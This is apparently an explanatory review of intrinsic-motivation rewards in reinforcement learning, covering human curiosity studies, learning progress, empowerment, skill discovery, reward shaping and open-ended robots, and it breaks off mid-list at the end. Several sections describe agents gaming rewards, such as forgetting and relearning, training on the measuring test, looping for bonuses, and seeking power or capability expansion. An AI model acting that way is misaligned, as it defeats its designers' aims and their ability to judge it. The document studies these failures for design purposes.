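In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) gave 382 adults a choice of four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, a participant picked a family, saw one of its members and guessed which of two foods it liked. In the easiest family, one visible feature decided the answer. The second family added an irrelevant feature, in the third the answer depended on two features together, and in the fourth the answer was random. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, participants chose freely for 250 turns. They received one dollar regardless of how well they did.

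One group of 196 participants had instructions to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. They spent 37 per cent of their turns on the random family, more than on any other. The other 186 participants had no such instructions and favoured the easiest family, with 33 per cent of their turns. Even so, 52 of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of those who expected a test. Expecting a test made people take on harder material, including the random family, which nobody could learn.

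To find out what guided these choices, Ten and colleagues fitted a model to each person's record:

attractiveness of a family = w₁ × recent success rate + w₂ × recent progress

They calculated the success rate from a person's last 15 guesses about a family, and progress by comparing the earlier of those guesses with the later ones. The full model described more than 70 per cent of participants better than a model with only one of the two terms, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. This is good evidence that progress affects people's choices, but not that people generally seek it. The average weight on progress was only 0.06 to 0.08 on a normalised scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.64, so many people must have had a negative weight, meaning they tended to leave a family as they got better at it.

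The people who did follow progress learned more. Of those who chose mainly by progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who mainly sought difficulty. The second group spent more of its time on the random family. However, the researchers grouped people by the choices they had made, and anyone who mastered the third family must have made progress while choosing it. Good learners may therefore look like progress-seekers even if something else led them to that family.

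Later studies found similar behaviour in other tasks. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues), people moved freely between environments with noisy but learnable sequences of events. They were more likely to stay while they were learning quickly, and they chose where to go next based partly on how much progress they expected and partly on how new the environment looked. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 Dutch four-year-olds guessed where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. The children preferred characters that were newer and offered more progress, and those who gave progress more weight learned better.

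It is less clear which kind of progress people track. Chartouny and colleagues cite an arithmetic experiment in which the absolute value of progress explained people's choices and changes in pupil size better than signed progress did. They add that there is no standard formula for progress and that researchers should compare the candidate formulas on a single task. Individual differences complicate the question. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* argues that group averages can hide the mechanisms behind exploration, which fits the wide variation in people's weights in the monster experiment. Such experiments also track choices over a single game, so they don't show whether progress has anything to do with an interest that lasts for years.

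### Earning progress without getting better

When the agent faces the same test throughout, its total reward for signed progress equals its real improvement, however it got there. In the three-activity example, the rewards add up to 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.30, which is the fall in error from 0.40 to 0.10. Mittal and Gupta (2026) prove the general result in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*. Every error except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so only the difference between those two remains. Even a random activity can therefore give only a limited reward. An agent that starts out 90 per cent sure of heads has an average squared error of 0.41 on a fair coin, and it can earn 0.16 by lowering that error to 0.25, but no more.

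The property disappears if the builder changes how drops in performance affect the reward. Suppose the agent forgets part of the learnable activity, so its error rises from 0.10 to 0.25, and then relearns it.

| Reward | Forgetting | Relearning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed progress | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Gains only | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Absolute progress | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Mittal and Gupta tested a reward for gains only, and in all 20 runs the total reward exceeded the agent's actual improvement. Rewarding absolute progress has the same weakness and gives twice as much reward for each cycle of forgetting and relearning. The agent doesn't have to forget on purpose. If practising chess makes it worse at Go and vice versa, it can alternate between them indefinitely and collect a reward every time without ending up better at either. This is a serious objection to the recommendation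 of Chartouny and colleagues, although they are right that an agent should return to what it has forgotten. A builder could use absolute progress to choose the next exercise, and signed progress on a fixed test to judge whether the agent is improving.

The agent must not be able to choose or study the test used to measure its progress. When Mittal and Gupta measured progress on exercises the agent had selected, they found about 40 times as much as on the fixed test. When they let the agent train on a test of only 24 examples, its score seemed to improve by 2.39, but its performance on new examples got worse by 1.50.

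Even a sound measure of progress may not help much. Mittal and Gupta compared several rewards on 32 families of grid puzzles, eight of them random. An agent that followed signed progress on the fixed test filled in 38.7 per cent of the relevant cells correctly, compared with 37.6 per cent for one that practised all the families equally. An agent that sought out prediction errors spent half its time on the random puzzles and got 33.8 per cent. Since three-quarters of the families were learnable, choosing at random wasted little time. Tracking progress made much more difference in Little-Zoo, where four goals in five were impossible.

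An agent that can invent exercises has another way to collect rewards, because each new exercise starts with a high error and can yield its own 0.30. This isn't a problem if the exercises share a general method, because the agent will soon do well on new ones at the first attempt and get no reward for them. But it could memorise one made-up telephone number after another and be rewarded each time for real but useless progress.

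Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a similar trap for agents rewarded for gaining information about the current state of the world. Every throw of a fair die gives such an agent new information, so it can keep throwing forever. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and doubts that any change to the agent can prevent it. He suggests limiting the agent's energy supply so that it has to leave the toy to find more. A fixed test would also stop the agent from earning rewards for learning telephone numbers, but it wouldn't reward learning anything else its designers had left out of it.

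## Rewarding an agent for control and for varied skills

An agent can earn rewards for novelty, surprise or learning progress without changing anything around it. For example, it might earn them for months by watching a busy street through a window. Competence rewards depend instead on what the agent's actions can cause, or on how many different things it has learned to do.

### Empowerment

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed one motive that might suit any animal or robot, which is to keep its options open. They called their measure of this empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into what it senses later:

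E(s) = max I(A; S′)

A is the agent's next action or next few actions, and S′ is what it senses afterwards. I is the mutual information between them, meaning how much someone who saw only S′ would learn about A. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing the actions, so empowerment describes what the agent could do from state s, whatever it actually does there.

If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes. A robot vacuum cleaner that can reach four squares from a crossroads has 2 bits of empowerment there. In a corridor, where it can only go forwards or back, it has 1 bit, and when it is stuck under a sofa it has 0. If it is rewarded for empowerment, it moves from the corridor to the crossroads and then has little reason to leave. Belikov points out that such an agent may settle in a small area from which it can reach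 many states.

Random outcomes don't count as control. Belikov shows this by splitting the mutual information in a given state into two parts:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

The first part is the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how varied they are. The second, which is subtracted from it, is the entropy that remains once the agent's action is known. A remote control whose four buttons each select a different channel scores 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If every button switches to one of four channels at random, the score is 2 − 2 = 0. This reward therefore gives an agent no reason to keep watching the noisy television that can trap an agent rewarded for surprise.

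The measure also depends on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on an endless grid, where it could step in four directions or stay put. It could reach 61 squares in five steps, so its empowerment was 5.93 bits wherever it started. A box that the agent could sense and push raised this to as much as 7.79 bits nearby, because the box's final position added to the number of outcomes. When the agent couldn't sense the box, its empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits. A box that it could sense but not push slightly lowered its empowerment by blocking its path.

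An agent has no empowerment once it dies, because its actions can no longer make any difference. An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore has a reason to stay alive, but the reward gives it no reason to leave other people's things alone. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that people who don't know what to do choose "actions leading to higher status, more power, money and control" as a rule of thumb.

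A robot with a camera can't list all its possible outcomes, so Belikov describes a reward that approximates the measure from below:

r = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

Here π is the probability with which the agent chose its action, and q is the probability that an inverse model assigns to that action given the result. If the agent picks among four actions at random, the reward is 2 bits when the inverse model always identifies the action correctly and averages 0 when the model does no better than chance.

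Other researchers use empowerment to measure agents without training them on it. The original version assumes that an agent commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) lets each action depend on what has happened so far, and applies the measure to a person who shares an environment with a robot. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) treats empowerment as a rough measure of general capability. It argues that an agent with more control can expect to do better if rewards are spread evenly over all states, although the tasks people set are hardly spread like that.

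### Learning skills that an observer can tell apart

Empowerment measures an agent's options but doesn't make it practise them. In skill discovery, the agent learns a whole set of behaviours before anyone gives it a task. The best-known method comes from Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, and researchers call it DIAYN after the title. With eight skills, it works like this:

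1. At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill number z from 1 to 8, all equally likely.
2. The policy receives z as an extra input and keeps it for the whole episode.
3. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state the agent visits and estimates the probability q that each skill is running.
4. The agent earns r = log q(z | s) − log p(z), where p(z) is 1/8.

If the skills all look alike, the discriminator can only assign each a probability of 1/8, and the reward is 0. If it gives the right skill a probability of one half, the reward is log 4, or 1.39 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). If the skills are perfectly distinct, the reward is log 8, about 2.08 nats. The agent also gets a small bonus for acting randomly, which pushes the skills apart because a skill that wanders is recognisable only if it stays well away from the others. Eysenbach and colleagues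 prove that in a simple grid world without this bonus, dividing the squares evenly between the skills is an optimal solution. They also describe the method as a form of empowerment in which each action is a whole skill.

The term −log p(z) is the same for every skill, but it gives the agent a reason to keep an episode going. Without it, the reward could never rise above zero, and the agent would do best to end each episode as soon as possible. Adding the term makes the reward positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance, so the agent gains from each extra step.

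An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, also learned how often to draw each skill. It drew the more distinctive skills more often, so only those improved, and it soon used only a few. The invented learner who gave up music for astronomy narrowed her interests in the same way. DIAYN prevents this by giving every skill the same fixed probability, much as a school timetable would.

With no task reward, a simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to jump and walk along many curves, but never in a straight line. Some skills happened to solve standard tasks, and agents that started from the best skill learned those tasks faster than agents that started from scratch.

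### Useless and unsafe skills

The reward depends only on how well the discriminator can tell the skills apart. A robot that lay on the floor in eight recognisable poses would collect the full 2.08 nats at every step. Real agents come close to this. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026) note in *COLLIE* that rewards based on mutual information can produce static behaviour, because skills can be easy to tell apart without covering much ground.

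Newer methods reward distance. They learn a map φ of the agent's states, treat each skill z as a direction on it, and pay the agent for how far it travels that way:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

A limit on how far apart the map can place two states stops the agent from earning more reward by stretching the map. Lying still now earns nothing, but the agent can still learn unwanted ways of moving. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, 2025) describes a cheetah robot that learned to roll in all directions. Entering a hazardous area can also earn reward, just like going anywhere else. Even a useful skill can take an unwelcome form. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back.

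### Steering discovery with human preferences

Hussonnois and colleagues add a second reward. A person repeatedly picks the better of two short clips of the agent, and a network learns from these choices to score behaviour. The agent then maximises the distance reward plus α times this score, so a larger α gives more acceptable but less varied skills.

They tested this in a simulated round room with four hazardous areas. After the agents had learned their skills, a controller combined them to reach random goals, without any information about the hazards. The cost in the table measures how much the agents entered the hazardous areas.

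| Method | Goals reached | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Distance reward only | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| Distance reward plus preferences | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Preferences first, variety second | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

Using preferences nearly halved the cost and hardly reduced the success rate. The third method was safer still, but its skills covered too little of the room. Guiding the skills takes plenty of feedback, however. With only 40 comparisons, the guided skills were about as badly aligned as the unguided ones. In most of the tests, a program supplied the preferences instead of a person. In the one test with human feedback, the researchers made 1,400 comparisons themselves in an hour, and the results were similar but noisier.

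In a harder environment, some of the unguided robots incurred low safety penalties only because they had not learned to move around. An assessor who saw only the low penalties could wrongly conclude that the robots were safe, and the error would become apparent once they learned to move better.

Comparisons become inefficient when developers want many kinds of behaviour. A person who is judging kicks can't use a pair of clips that shows running and jumping. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) prove that the chance of an informative comparison falls in proportion to the number of behaviour types. They instead ask people to name the behaviour in a single clip or mark it irrelevant, and this feedback doesn't become less useful as types are added.

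COLLIE needs only the labels good, neutral and bad. It spreads each label to nearby states on the learned map and multiplies the distance reward by a weight between 0 and 2. For example, a state at distance 0 from a bad example and 3 from the nearest good and neutral ones gets a weight of about 0.14. Luan and colleagues report that their agents avoided hazards and did almost as well on later tasks as agents with perfect guidance. The method assumes that consecutive states are usually about equally desirable, which is least accurate at places like the top of a staircase, where the assumption matters most. The weight also reduces the reward for entering a bad area but doesn't make it a penalty.

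Yang uses a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) instead of the human judge to score the agent's states. This removed the rolling and flipping, and it can steer an agent towards behaviour that is hard to define in a formula. However, the agent may learn unsafe skills if the model misjudges what is safe.

### Choosing between the signals

The families of reward differ most in what happens once the agent knows its surroundings well.

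| Reward for | Where the agent earns most | In familiar surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Where it predicts badly | Fades, except at noise |
| Rare states | Where it has seldom been | Fades |
| Learning progress | Where its errors are falling fastest | Fades |
| Empowerment | Where it controls the most outcomes | Stays high |
| Distinct skills | Where only one skill goes | Stays high |

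When a reward fades, the agent moves on to something else or follows the task reward. A reward for control stays at full strength for as long as the agent has control, so a builder can't rely on it fading.

Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), compared six intrinsic rewards in small simulated worlds, most of them with 100 states. They scored each agent on how fast it found every state, how accurately it learned the effects of its actions, and how evenly it spread its visits. The ranking depended heavily on the layout:

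- Where many one-way routes led back to the same room, agents that sought novelty found new states fastest. Agents that sought surprise or information tried every action and kept falling back into the room.
- Where one room had many exits to distant places, novelty did worse at learning the effects of actions, because the agent avoided returning to the room to try the other exits.
- Where one room had random outcomes, agents that sought surprise tended to stay in it.
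- In a long chain of states, novelty was among the best rewards for finding states. In a branching tree it was among the worst.

Agents rewarded for empowerment did badly everywhere. They had to learn how their world worked, and they assumed that an untried action could lead anywhere. Unexplored places therefore seemed to offer no control, and the agents stayed where they had already been. Klyubin and colleagues had avoided this problem by calculating empowerment from the true rules of the grid.

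Across 135 types of environment, an equal mixture of novelty and information gain (the size of the change in the agent's model after each step) came close to the best result on every measure. The mixture is therefore a sensible default for a builder who knows little about the environment. But the agents tested could keep an exact table of every state and action, so the result may not hold for robots with cameras.

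### Twenty rewards and nine flies

*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compared the families with fruit flies. Earlier researchers had recorded the brain activity of nine flies walking on a ball in the dark. Activity in one region weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right about 8 to 15 seconds later.

Kutscher and colleagues trained 20 agents in a realistic simulated fly body, each with a different intrinsic reward and no task. The rewards covered curiosity, entropy (varied experience) and competence. Ten times a second, each agent chose one of seven actions, such as walking forwards, turning hard left or grooming. After 50 million choices, the researchers stopped the training and put each agent on a virtual ball, with sight and smell switched off.

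Nine of the 20 agents never turned, or turned only one way, in at least some of the tests. DIAYN matched the flies best overall. Its network activity predicted the direction of later turns with 82.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.5 per cent for the flies' brain activity and 50 per cent for chance. Recent movement alone predicted turns with 74.7 per cent accuracy for DIAYN and 60.5 per cent for the flies, so in both cases internal activity was about 1.1 times as accurate as movement. Never Give Up, a curiosity method, came closer to the accuracy of the flies' brain activity, at 65.4 per cent, but its movements predicted its turns slightly better than its internal activity did.

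DIAYN also reproduced the differences between individual flies, some of which habitually turn more to one side. Each of the nine 30-minute tests used a single skill, different from the rest, and the skills' turning habits varied about as widely as those of the nine flies. Turning habits varied much less under another skill-discovery method tested on the same schedule, so the schedule alone can't explain the result.

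The match is weaker evidence about what motivates a fly. DIAYN was considerably more predictable than the animals, and nine flies are a small sample. The comparison also treats each fly as one skill, which fits a population of flies with different fixed habits better than it fits a single fly that wants a varied repertoire. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that evolution may have spread the strategies across individuals.

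### Whether curiosity pushes an agent to expand

All these agents had fixed bodies and sensors. Csaky considers agents that can change theirs, and argues that "curiosity creates pressure for capability expansion". Such an agent should improve its eyesight, actuators or computing power, whichever most limits its learning progress. In Csaky's formula, the agent maximises its discounted learning progress minus penalties for observing, acting, computing and remembering.

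Suppose a robot has learned almost everything its camera can show it. A better camera would open up ten new activities, each worth 0.30 in progress, for a total of 3.0. The new camera is worth buying if it costs 2, but not if it costs 4. If all the progress came 100 steps later and γ were 0.99, it would be worth only 1.1 today, so the robot would keep its old camera even if the new one cost 2.

The argument holds for an ideal planner, but a real agent can't tell beforehand how much a new camera would help it learn. The empowerment agents in Gruaz and colleagues' study stayed at home for a similar reason, even though they could have had more control elsewhere.

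An older experiment gives mixed support. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv used simulated evolution to select bodies for empowerment, with a very small penalty for each additional action. Bodies could have up to ten actions, but evolution settled on four near the centre of the world and two or three further out, because more would have added no control. When the researchers allowed longer jumps, empowerment at the outer positions rose from about 2.8 bits to 4, the most the sensor could register, with only four actions. However, these bodies evolved under a reward for control, rather than through a curious agent's choice to upgrade itself.

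Csaky has proposed experiments but not yet reported any. The prediction is that an agent will add better sensors, actions or communication only when this improves its long-term return, and will stop when it no longer does. It would count against the prediction if an agent never made these improvements despite clear gains, or if it kept expanding even when this lowered its return, which would worry a safety assessor more.

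Neither failure would be easy to interpret, since an agent might ignore a good upgrade only because it plans badly. A stronger test would reward one agent for learning progress and an identical agent for an assigned task, then let both buy a sensor that helps with learning but not with the task. If curiosity creates the pressure, the agent rewarded for learning progress should buy the sensor more often than the other agent does, and should buy it less often as the price rises. The experimenters should also sell a dummy sensor that adds no information. An agent that kept buying the dummy after trying it would have a preference for upgrades that learning progress can't explain.

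## Combining curiosity with an assigned task

Developers usually give an agent an intrinsic reward for curiosity to help it learn an assigned task, not just to make it explore. The usual worry is that this reward will distract the agent from the task. The reverse can happen in people, when an outside reward weakens an existing interest.

### Why a designer might reward something other than the task

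It seems natural to reward an agent for exactly what its designer wants. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, argue that another reward often works better. They separate the designer's measure of success, F, from the reward r that the agent learns from, and define the best reward by its results:

r* = the r that gives the highest expected F(h)

Here h is everything that happens to the agent during its lifetime while it learns from r. The designer can always choose a reward that copies F, so the best reward never does worse than the copy. The best reward can do better if the agent has too little time, memory or foresight to find the best policy.

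In one experiment, a simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps on a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, visible only from that square. Once the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans its moves with a model it learns from experience, but the model uses only what the bird currently senses, so the bird can't keep track of which corridors it has just checked.

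The designer's measure F is the number of worms eaten. Singh and colleagues searched for the best reward of this form:

r = w₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + w₂ × (1 − 1/c)

c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place, so the second part is a bonus for doing something it hasn't done lately. The table shows averages over 200 simulated worlds.

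| Reward | w₁ | w₂ | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that was rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It got stuck because it expected worms where it had found them before. The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on the curiosity bonus as on eating, which made the bird search the corridors systematically for its whole life.

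Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested how much this benefit depends on the agent's limits. In one version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Curiosity helped at intermediate depths, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning. When the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, no reward did better than the one for eating. In a longer run of the version with unseen worms, the curiosity bonus made up for only part of the bird's missing memory. With the best reward, the bird got 0.075 worms a step, while a bird that could remember which corridors it had checked got 0.115.

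Sorg and colleagues expect the advantage of a separate reward to shrink as agents become less limited. A builder who moves to a more capable agent should therefore retest whether the bonus still helps.

The argument also assumes that the designer can measure success and try out many rewards. In a related experiment, Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions one after another, which would be impossible with a real robot. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) instead adjusts the reward gradually while the agent is running. Both methods still rely on F, so if F is a poor measure of what the designer wants, a better search will only find a reward that produces more of the wrong behavior.

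### When a bonus keeps the agent from finishing

Suppose an agent can finish its task at any time. Finishing gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Waiting one step lowers the discounted reward from 10 to 9.9, so each step of delay reduces it by about 0.1.

If we now add a constant bonus of 0.5 for every step of exploration, exploring forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99), or 50, so the agent never finishes. Reducing the bonus doesn't produce a sensible compromise, because the agent still explores forever with a bonus of 0.11 but finishes at once, without exploring, with a bonus of 0.09.

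A count bonus of 0.5/√n on the nth step works better. It stays above 0.1 until step 25, so the agent explores for about 25 steps and then finishes the task. The delay reduces the value of the task reward from 10 to 7.8. If the count carries over to the next episode, the bonus is too small to matter and the agent finishes immediately. If the count resets, the agent loses about 25 steps in every episode.

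A bonus for prediction error may not fade at all. In the coin toss example described earlier, it stays at 0.25 a step, which is worth 25 over an endless episode, so an agent that could keep watching coin tosses would never finish either.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm were teaching an agent to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward again on every lap. A year later Ng, Harada and Russell, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that one kind of bonus can't have this effect:

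bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential, Φ, can be any function that gives each state a number. The bonus for each step is the potential of the state the agent enters, discounted by one step, minus the potential of the state it leaves. By the theorem, adding this bonus never changes which policies are best. Without further assumptions about the environment, the only other change guaranteed to keep the same policies best is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

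The proof rests on adding up the discounted bonuses. Over three steps they come to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel, much as the errors did for signed learning progress on a fixed test. The agent can't change Φ(s₀), because it starts in that state. It may be able to change the last potential by choosing where the episode ends, so developers have to set the potential to 0 at the end. Otherwise, if entering a cellar with a potential of 15 ended the episode, an agent might prefer that to finishing its task for a reward of 10.

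In the example, the agent is in a room with a potential of 5, next to a room with a potential of 8. The first two rows of the table are for comparison.

| Bonus | Finish now | Explore for one step, then finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9.9 |
| Constant 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 + 9.9 = 10.4 |
| Potential, staying in the room | 10 − 5 = 5 | −0.05 + 0.99 × 5 = 4.9 |
| Potential, going next door | 10 − 5 = 5 | 2.92 + 0.99 × 2 = 4.9 |

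The agent earns 2.92 for going next door but then gets only 2 for finishing. The potential lowers the value of every option by 5, so finishing at once is still better by 0.1. But the bonus can speed up training if the potential rises towards the goal, because the agent then gets feedback on each step instead of waiting for the reward of 10.

Ordinary curiosity bonuses don't have this form. The theorem requires each state to have a fixed potential, which can't produce a count bonus that shrinks with every visit. Ordinary bonuses also lack the final adjustment the formula requires when the task ends. A constant bonus of 0.5 per step would fit the formula if every state except the end had a potential of −50, but the agent would then have to receive an extra 50 for finishing.

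Singh and colleagues point out a drawback of the guarantee. A bonus that never changes the best policy can't help the bird, because the best plan under its faulty model is the one that gets it stuck. The builder therefore has to decide whether the agent could eventually learn the best policy from the task reward. If it could, a bonus of the theorem's form is the safer choice. If it lacks the memory or the time, the bonus has to change its behaviour permanently, and the builder must check the results against the real aim.

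### Fading the bonus or letting results set its weight

The simplest remedy is to fade the bonus during training. If the constant 0.5 falls steadily to 0 over 1,000 rounds, it drops below 0.1 after round 800, and from then on finishing is the better choice. Fading removes the reward for novelty, but it may not stop the agent from valuing novelty. The schedule is hard to choose, because an agent that hasn't found the task reward by round 800 may never find it.

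Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, use the agent's results to set the balance. Ideally, they would let an agent be curious only if it earned as much task reward as the best possible agent without curiosity. Nobody knows that maximum in advance, so their method trains two policies together:

1. One policy learns from the task reward alone.
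2. The other learns from (1 + α) · r_task + r_intrinsic.
3. If the curious policy earns less task reward than its partner, the program raises α. If it earns more, the program lowers α.

In the worked example, the curious policy gets no task reward while its partner gets 10, so α rises. Once α passes 4, a step of delay loses more reward than the 0.5 that exploring adds, so the curious policy finishes too.

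Chen and colleagues tested this on 61 Atari games, with random network distillation as the bonus. With a fixed weight on the bonus, an agent had a 49 per cent chance of beating one trained on the task reward alone, so curiosity was about as likely to hurt as to help. Their method raised the chance to 65 per cent, and it beat a fading bonus 59 per cent of the time. In most games α rose during training, which is roughly what a fading schedule does, but in some it fell because the agent needed to explore more towards the end.

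These percentages measure how often a method wins, not by how much. In the games where curiosity already helped, the new method scored an average of 436 on a normalised scale, compared with 427 for a fixed bonus with rescaled task rewards. The uncertainty was far larger than that difference, so the method's main benefit seems to be in games where curiosity had been a distraction. Its gains were also less consistent when it used the bonus that Pathak and colleagues designed, so it may need retuning for each kind of curiosity bonus.

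### Taking the bonus back at the end

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to make ordinary curiosity bonuses cancel out over an episode. The agent receives its bonuses as usual, and on the last step the program subtracts them all. To make up for discounting, it first divides each bonus by γ once for every step since the agent earned it. If γ is 0.99, an agent that earns 0.5 on each of 24 steps and finishes on the next one has received 12, and the program subtracts 13.6. Discounted to the start of the episode, the bonuses and the subtraction cancel exactly.

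This works only if the episode has a last step. An agent that could explore forever would never have to give anything back, so developers need to set a time limit.

Deducting the curiosity bonuses at the end of an episode can also mislead an agent during training. The bonuses are nearly always positive, so the last step brings a large penalty, and the agent may learn to avoid the places where episodes end, including the goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore subtract the average bonus from each bonus, which makes the expected deduction zero.

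Both versions were tested in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was a constant divided by the number of times the agent had visited the state in that episode, so it did not shrink from one episode to the next.

| Bonus | Training steps (weak bonus) | Steps to goal (weak bonus) | Training steps (strong bonus) | Steps to goal (strong bonus) |
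|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 million | 35.9 | Never learned | – |
| Ordinary | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid | 2.29 million | 37.1 | Never learned | – |
| Repaid, average subtracted | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

The tests with a strong bonus also used a higher discount factor, which made the task harder and explains why the agent without a bonus failed there. The agent got the best result when the average was subtracted and failed completely when it wasn't. The theorem covers both versions, but its guarantee is about the best policy and doesn't ensure that a real agent will find it.

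With the weak bonus, the ordinary version learned fastest. Forbes and colleagues suggest that in easy tasks an agent may learn too early that its bonuses will later be taken back, leaving no net gain, and so stop responding to them.

In a second test, an agent had to walk along a cliff to a goal. An agent using random network distillation never reached the goal, but one using the version that later takes the bonus back, with the average subtracted, did as well as an agent with no bonus. On a much longer cliff, none of the agents settled on a reliable route.

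*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) widens the theory by describing a general family of conversions and proving that it includes every method of this type that preserves the best policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) repeats that the original conversion requires a bonus that doesn't depend on the agent's future actions, which rules out empowerment.

Fading is the easiest remedy to try. Chen and colleagues' method has been tested most broadly and needs no schedule, but it has to train two policies. Repayment has the strongest proof and takes almost no extra computation, though the evidence that it helps comes from small grids.

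### Robots that learn before they have a task

A household robot may have to start learning before anyone knows what its owner will want. In open-ended learning, the robot acquires skills by following intrinsic rewards, and people give it tasks later. Since its time is limited, it may learn only a little about everything, including much that nobody will need. *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024) formalizes a proposed remedy, which is to give the robot a purpose, a general statement of what its users want.

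*Purpose-driven Open-Ended Learning* (Morelli and Santucci, 2025) adds a purpose to an existing learning program called H-GRAIL. When a goal has satisfied the user, the robot favours similar goals, even if those haven't earned any reward yet. For example, if putting away a cup pleased the user, the robot might practise with plates before trying the curtains. The program could still discover things for itself, but in a grid world and on a real robot it earned more rewards from the user than a version driven only by intrinsic motivation, especially when there were many distracting goals.

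Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Learning Through Users' Purposes*, let the user state the purpose aloud, for example "learn to manipulate blue objects". A language model picks the relevant ones from a list of objects the camera has detected, and the robot's arm starts near one of them. The robot earns three equally weighted rewards: for novelty, for keeping its gripper within 15 centimetres of a relevant object, and for lifting the object at least 5 centimetres.

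In a simulation with three coloured cubes and two boxes, the robot became better than robots without a purpose at reaching for, pushing and placing the relevant cube. It also learned, without any reward for doing so, to put the cube in a box, which the others never began to learn. It did somewhat worse with the irrelevant cubes. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only three training runs for each purpose.

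These rewards would fail the theorem's test, since the robot could collect one forever by holding its gripper beside a cube. That matters less here because the robot has two policies. One explores and earns the curiosity rewards, while the other learns from the recorded experience how to reach any goal the user shows it in a picture. The second policy does the user's work and isn't trained on the curiosity rewards, but the robot can still break things while it explores.

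A purpose guides what a robot learns but doesn't limit what the robot may do. For example, a robot told to learn about toys could learn to pull them out of a child's hands.

### Acceptable misalignment

Even a perfect balance between curiosity and the task protects only the task reward, which may leave out things people care about. Researchers on value alignment try to make a system's goals and actions agree with human values. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that full alignment is impossible in both theory and practice for robots capable of open-ended learning.

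They consider two ways of achieving it. Developers could try to build a robot that is itself a moral agent, able to tell right from wrong and choose accordingly. This might require something like consciousness, and the robot could still arrive at values different from ours. Developers could instead give the robot a set of values to follow, but someone would have to choose those values on behalf of people who disagree. A short list would leave much open to interpretation, and a long one might contain conflicts. People's values also change, and nobody knows how to convey all their exceptions and background assumptions to a machine.

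Van Lier and colleagues conclude that some incidents will always occur, and that even a closely aligned robot might learn something unacceptable. They compare the problem to building a playground, where no design can prevent every fall, but builders can lower the climbing frame, soften the ground and remove sharp edges. For them, the important question is whether the residual risk, the potential for harm that remains after all precautions, is acceptable. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to judge this risk acceptable, but doesn't fully specify how to make that judgment.

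They propose three requirements, which a robot learning its way around a kitchen can illustrate:

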